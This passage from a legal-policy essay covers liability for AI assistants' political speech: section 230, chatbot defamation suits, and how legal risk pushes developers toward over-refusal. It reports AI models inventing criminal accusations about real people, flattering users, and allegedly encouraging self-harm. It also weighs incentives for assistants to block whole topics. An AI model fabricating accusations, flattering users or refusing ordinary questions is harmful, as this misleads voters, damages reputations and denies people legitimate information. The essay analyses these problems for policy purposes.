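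The narrowest rule would require an assistant to quote a candidate's published statements accurately when a user asks for them, even if the developer finds them offensive. The candidate has already written the words, as with the no-censorship rule. The rule would do little harm, since the user could find the same words on the candidate's website, and the assistant could add context or point out an error.

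Even this rule would need limits. If candidates could qualify as easily as write-in candidates do under the FCC's test, someone could enter a race mainly to make every assistant repeat false polling dates or an official's home address. An exception for voting procedures and private personal information would cover those cases without letting the developer block the candidate's opinions. The rule would help a voter who wanted to read a candidate's own words on immigration, but an aide who wanted a new attack advertisement would still depend on the developer's policies.

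## Who would be liable for what an assistant is forced to say

After *WDAY*, the Farmers Union could still sue A. C. Townley over his speech. Suppose a voter asks an AI assistant whether anyone has accused the Senate candidate's rival of corruption. The assistant answers that he took $50,000 from a contractor in exchange for a vote. Nobody has accused him of this, and the model made up the payment. The voter only asked a question, so the rival has no claim against her. If a statute also shields the developer, he has nobody to sue.

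In other cases a person shares the blame. If the aide tells the assistant that the rival sold his vote and asks for a script, the accusation comes from the aide, and the rival can sue the campaign that broadcasts it. But if the aide asks only for a script about the contractor's donations and the assistant adds the $50,000 bribe, the rival could lose even against the campaign that published the false claim. As a politician, he has to prove that the campaign knew the claim was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, and an aide who trusted the assistant may only have been careless.

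The reasoning in *WDAY*, that a state may not punish a station for doing what the law compels, would not protect a developer whose assistant invented a bribe while writing a harsh script. The assistant could have complied with a non-refusal mandate without inventing anything. The reasoning supports protecting the developer only from liability for false claims that the user supplied.

### Whether section 230 covers generated text

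Section 230 would shield a developer only if another "information content provider" supplied the answer. The statute defines that term as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information", according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*. A developer partly responsible for creating an answer can therefore lose the protection even if the user is also partly responsible.

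Courts have narrowed this test. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit asked whether a website had materially contributed to what made the content unlawful, which correcting a user's spelling would not do. Under that test, an assistant that tightens the aide's accusation has a plausible defence, but one that invents the bribe does not, because the voter's question contained nothing defamatory.

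The Institute for Security and Technology points out that no one clearly fits the definition. The user did not write the answer, the developer did not choose its words, and the model is not a legal person. But the developer trained the model and sells its answers, and the words "in part" in the definition do not require anyone to have chosen each sentence.

Supporters of immunity emphasise the user's role. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, writing about tools that help advertisers on social media, argue that a generative tool is neutral because it works the same way whether or not the user has an unlawful purpose, and that its output depends on what the user types. This defence is reasonable when an advertiser asks for a lie, but much weaker when someone asks an honest question and gets a false answer.

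Opponents reply that section 230 assumes someone else provided the information. In Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot*, a lawyer for one of the people now suing Google argues that the defence should fail if the false claim did not exist in any form before the chatbot published it. She answers the objection that models only rearrange words they have encountered with Eugene Volokh's point that people do that too and can still commit libel. Volokh and Jane Bambauer make the same case against immunity in *Can AI Libel You* (2026).

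At a 2023 Supreme Court argument, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that text an AI system generates goes beyond what section 230 protects, according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 Won't Be a Savior for Generative AI*. Chris Cox, who co-wrote section 230 as a member of Congress, also thinks it does not cover chatbots, as Brown reports in *Does Section 230 Protect AI*, but neither man's opinion settles the law.

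The nearest rulings concern advertising. In March 2026 a federal court in California rejected Meta's section 230 defence in *Bouck v. Meta* because the company's generative AI had allegedly contributed to the text of the advertisements. The same month, in *Suddeth*, Meta won on section 230 because the plaintiffs had focused on how its algorithms amplified advertisements. The court later dismissed *Bouck* because federal securities law displaced the claims, according to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog. *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024) held that a website keeps its section 230 protection when it uses generative AI to moderate posts, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts*. In July 2026 two lawyers at Munger, Tolles & Olson observed that courts were becoming more reluctant to dismiss generative AI cases early under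 section 230.

Congress could settle whether section 230 gives AI companies immunity for what their systems generate. Senator Josh Hawley's No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act would have made clear that it does not, but Senator Ted Cruz's objection blocked the bill. Fortune (2025) quotes the lawyer Collin Walke, who thinks Hawley proposed it because he expected courts to interpret section 230 as broadly as they could, though the rulings of 2026 suggest that they may not.

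Under present law, a developer is probably immune if it displays a candidate's own labelled statement, but probably not if its model invents a bribery allegation. If the aide and the model wrote a draft together, immunity depends on which of them contributed the falsehood, and the developer would need the record of the conversation to prove who did.

### Defamation suits over model output

The most fully litigated American case began when the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation. ChatGPT told him the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of defrauding and embezzling from the foundation. Walters was not a party to the suit, and nobody had accused him of either offence. He sued OpenAI in Georgia in June 2023. The judge let the case go forward without giving reasons, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. In May 2025,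 after both sides had gathered evidence, the judge ruled for OpenAI.

Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court later discussed that ruling in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). In *Walters*, the Georgia court considered how a reasonable reader would have understood the answer, given OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, and whether Riehl had believed it. Walters also had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this particular answer would probably be false. His argument that OpenAI knew its product sometimes made things up was not enough.

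The Delaware plaintiff, Robby Starbuck, is a conservative activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes. He had already sued Meta because its chatbot falsely claimed that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Meta settled by hiring him to advise it on "ideological and political bias" in its chatbot, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. The settlement, whose other terms are secret, gave a political activist some influence over how a major assistant handles politics. A plaintiff with a good libel claim can therefore pressure developers, as opponents of neutrality rules worry that officials will.

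Starbuck sued Google in October 2025 over 22 statements that its AI products had produced in about nine weeks. They included invented criminal convictions, an invented ex-wife and a shooting that never happened. Google does not contend that any of the statements is true. It asked Adams to dismiss the suit, arguing that Starbuck had not shown that anyone else received the statements, that Google knew they were false or was reckless, or that he had suffered damage. Google did not seek dismissal under Section 230, and it assumed for the purposes of the motion that a model's output can be defamatory.

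Adams refused to dismiss the case on July 24, 2026. Delaware lets a claim proceed if success is possible, even if it is not probable, and Starbuck needed that low standard for some of his allegations. Google's AI was his source for the claims that 2,843,917 people had received falsehoods about him and that Google had deliberately designed the AI to damage people whose politics its executives disliked. Google replied that Starbuck could hardly trust the AI on these points while accusing it of lying about everything else. Adams would not rule out, before seeing any evidence, that the AI was right about them. A model's description of its own design is poor evidence, and the outcome of the trial may depend on better proof.

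Starbuck's letters matter more for designing a liability rule. He wrote to Google's legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025, before any of the 22 statements. A public figure has to prove that particular people inside a company knew a statement was false or were reckless about whether it was, which is difficult when no employee has read the answer. Letters might provide that proof. Adams thought it possible that the people responsible for Google's AI received Starbuck's letters and did nothing, though they could have corrected the problem.

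James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, makes a similar argument in Illinois. He says that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, falsely described him as serving a life sentence for murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that he complained in May 2025, that Google privately apologised, and that new false statements appeared as late as September 2026. A judge let part of his case proceed that month. Mealey's *Google* (2026) reports that Google had argued that its disclaimers meant ordinary users would not take the summaries as fact, but the judge found that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared.

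The Munich Regional Court has gone further, issuing a preliminary ruling that Google was directly responsible for AI summaries that linked two local publishers to scams, according to UTS (2026). Google had left the claims up after the publishers sent a cease-and-desist letter, ASIS International (2026) reports. It told the court that users could check the linked sources. The judges rejected this argument and called the summaries Google's own statements, according to Spill's *Large Libel Models*.

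Nobody had warned OpenAI about Walters. Starbuck, Keene and the Munich publishers say that they complained and that the falsehoods continued. PPC Land reported that no American court had awarded damages for a chatbot's libel by late 2025. It is therefore too early to conclude that a warning is enough to win, but the American suits that survived early dismissal in 2026 depend heavily on the company having been warned.

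### Suits that push developers towards refusing

A larger group of suits concerns physical harm. Tone (2026) reports in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI*, an article from the free speech group FIRE, that one tracker lists nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. Plaintiffs blame assistants for suicides, violence and bad medical advice, and many argue that the assistant should have declined to respond or ended the conversation.

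Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the state accuses them of ignoring safety warnings and selling a product that encourages self-harm and violence while telling users it was safe. The suit combines claims of product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). Florida prosecutors are also criminally investigating ChatGPT's conversations with the gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025.

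According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, the complaint cites an analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". Agreeing with a user is different from fulfilling a request, but a company responding to this criticism would make its assistant more willing to say no. In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026)). Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that the attorney general has also asked for an order barring OpenAI from developing models without guardrails from outside parties and from offering ChatGPT to minors. California's own suit, brought in November over cybersecurity incidents, also faults OpenAI for inadequate safeguards (California Attorney General's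 Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026)).

OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the Florida State shooting. It argues that it is not liable when criminals misuse factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Some older law supports its position. Tone recounts the case of two people who needed liver transplants after eating poisonous mushrooms that an encyclopedia described as safe. The Ninth Circuit held that the publisher was not liable, partly because authors would otherwise avoid any subject in which a mistake could hurt someone.

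Tone expects AI developers to react more strongly than publishers would. An editor can read a book before publication, but nobody can read every answer a model will write, so a nervous developer would block whole subjects. NetChoice (2026), a trade association, made the same prediction to Minnesota legislators about a bill that would bar chatbots from giving advice that requires a professional licence. NetChoice represents companies that want less liability, but American broadcasters reacted similarly after *Sorensen*. Courts may limit the suits. Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, argues that claims over the harmful effect of a chatbot's words will usually fail under the First Amendment, but defamation claims can succeed because the Amendment does not protect defamation.

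### Paying to refuse and paying to answer

A non-refusal mandate without a liability shield would expose the developer to penalties whether its assistant answered or refused. Take again the invented fine of $1,000 for each wrongful refusal. If one answer in 10,000 to a certain kind of question leads to a $2 million judgment, each answer costs the developer $200 on average, less than the fine, so it answers. If one in 1,000 does, each answer costs $2,000 on average, and the developer saves money by refusing and paying the fine. The mandate would therefore fail for the riskiest political questions, unless the legislature raised the fine until dangerous answers were cheaper than refusals.

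Limiting the mandate to lawful requests would not solve this problem, because the voter's question about the rival was lawful. The developer could learn only later that the answer was defamatory.

OpenAI faced a version of this problem in April 2026. A woman sued the company, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had fed his delusions about her. OpenAI had suspended his account, and a San Francisco judge ordered the company to keep it locked until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order would presumably override a duty to serve him. Before the order, though, OpenAI could have faced penalties for locking him out if a mandate covered closed accounts, or a lawsuit from the woman if it let him back in.

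A complete shield from liability removes the $2,000 from the calculation as well as the $200. The developer then pays nothing in court for answering, however dangerous the answer, so it has no legal reason to spend money on accuracy.

### Four liability rules applied to one false bribe

Suppose 2,000 people receive the invented claim about the $50,000 bribe before the rival's lawyer writes to the developer, and 8,000 more would receive it by Election Day if the developer did nothing. The claim also harms the contractor, who never paid anyone. Suppose that for each person who receives it, the claim does $20 of provable harm to the rival and another $20 to the contractor. These figures are also invented.

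The rival has to prove knowledge or recklessness, and probably cannot do so for the first 2,000 readers. The contractor is a private person, and most states let private people recover from a careless publisher. The table shows the most each could recover from the developer if the developer ignored the letter and lost in court.

| Rule | Rival | Contractor | What the developer would probably do |
|---|---|---|---|
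| No shield | $160,000 | $200,000 | Avoid questions about candidates' honesty, or check answers against sources |
| Full immunity | Nothing | Nothing | Whatever its reputation requires |
| Immunity only for candidates' verbatim, attributed messages | $160,000 | $200,000 | Carry those messages and be cautious in its own answers |
| Immunity that ends after notice | $160,000 | $160,000 | Answer, then block the claim when the letter arrives |

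With no shield, the rival is in the same position as under the notice rule, because the constitutional standard for politicians already protects a developer that does not know about the lie. The developer's added risk comes from suits by private people like the contractor, and from the cost of defending even the suits it wins. To limit both, a developer could decline to discuss corruption in current races. Voters would then lose accurate answers along with false ones, and under a non-refusal mandate the developer would be fined for declining.

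Full immunity leaves the victims with the whole $400,000 loss. The rival could sue a voter who repeated the story, but a voter who believed it would usually win. Competition and bad publicity would give the developer some reason to correct the model, though more if the victim is a Senate candidate than an obscure contractor. If the immunity also covered physical injury, it would end many of the suits that now push developers to prevent harm. A compensation fund, like the one that a charge on telegrams could have financed, would repay the victims, but it would do little to make answers more accurate unless developers of less accurate models paid more into it.

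The third rule most resembles broadcasting law. If the candidate alleges the bribe in a labelled advertisement or statement, the developer is immune and the rival sues her. She chose to make the accusation, is easy to find, and can say what evidence she had. Section 230 already seems to cover text that someone else supplied, so the rule would probably add only certainty. It would not cover the invented answer, and the immunity would have to end if the model reworded her statement.

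This rule also doesn't protect a developer when a mandate compels it to draft the aide's own false accusation. The developer's risk is smaller than it looks, though, because repeating the accusation to the aide who made it harms nobody's reputation. Most of the damage comes when the campaign broadcasts it. A legislature could extend the immunity to accusations that appear in the user's request, if the developer kept a record of the request.

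Under the notice rule, a developer that blocks the claim as soon as it gets the letter pays nothing. The two victims bear the $80,000 loss from the first 2,000 readers, and the other 8,000 never see the lie. The old telegraph rule was similar, since Western Union could be liable for a message that its employee knew was malicious. The usual objection is that a politician who really took a bribe would send a letter too, and the developer would delete a true story to be safe. That was a strong argument for protecting the telephone company from Bishop Anderson, because the company had no good way to check the claims in Jackson's recording. A developer can at least look for a published source. If a newspaper reported the bribe, the assistant can cite the report and keep the answer. If the developer finds no source, the model has probably made the story up.

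A harder problem is that models can generate new false claims. Google's AI products attributed many different offences to Starbuck after his letters. Keene says that he complained about an invented life sentence and that a later summary called him a drug "kingpin". If a notice covers only the exact claim it quotes, the rival would have to write a new letter for every variation. If it covers anything false about him, the developer would be liable for any future error about anyone who has complained, and its safest course would be to stop discussing those people. A workable statute might cover the same accusation in any wording and require the developer to test whether it still appears. Any non-refusal mandate would also need an exception for answers that a developer blocks after receiving a notice.

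### Facts that would favour one rule over another

The case for protecting developers is strongest when the user who supplied the falsehood can be identified and can pay damages. Registered campaigns have names, officers and bank accounts, which a developer could verify before offering campaign tools. A person with a free account and a throwaway email address may be impossible to find or unable to pay. If most damaging accusations came from verified campaigns, a legislature could safely give developers immunity for claims that appear in those campaigns' requests. The same immunity for anonymous users' requests would leave many victims uncompensated if those users made most of the accusations.

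Developers' records could show how often models invent accusations and how often users request them. An outside auditor could sample false claims about candidates and check whether each first appeared in the user's prompt or the model's answer. If models invented a large share of them, that would count heavily against full immunity, since only the developer could then prevent most of the harm.

The notice rule depends on whether developers can remove one falsehood without removing much else. The auditor could test this after a complaint by asking about the rival in 1,000 different ways and counting how often the assistant repeats the false bribery claim and how often it refuses to answer an ordinary question about his record. If the claim nearly always disappeared and the assistant still answered ordinary questions, the notice rule would protect victims without depriving voters of much information.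 If developers could stop the lie only by making the assistant refuse to discuss the rival at all, a legislature would have to choose between protecting his reputation and preserving voters' access to information about him.

Damages would also come too late for a candidate who lost because of the lie. A developer that keeps users' conversations could search them for the false claim and send a correction to the people who received it, which a radio station cannot do because it doesn't know who was listening. If such searches proved accurate and did not intrude too far on users' privacy, a legislature could make immunity for the first 2,000 answers depend on sending 2,000 corrections before the election.
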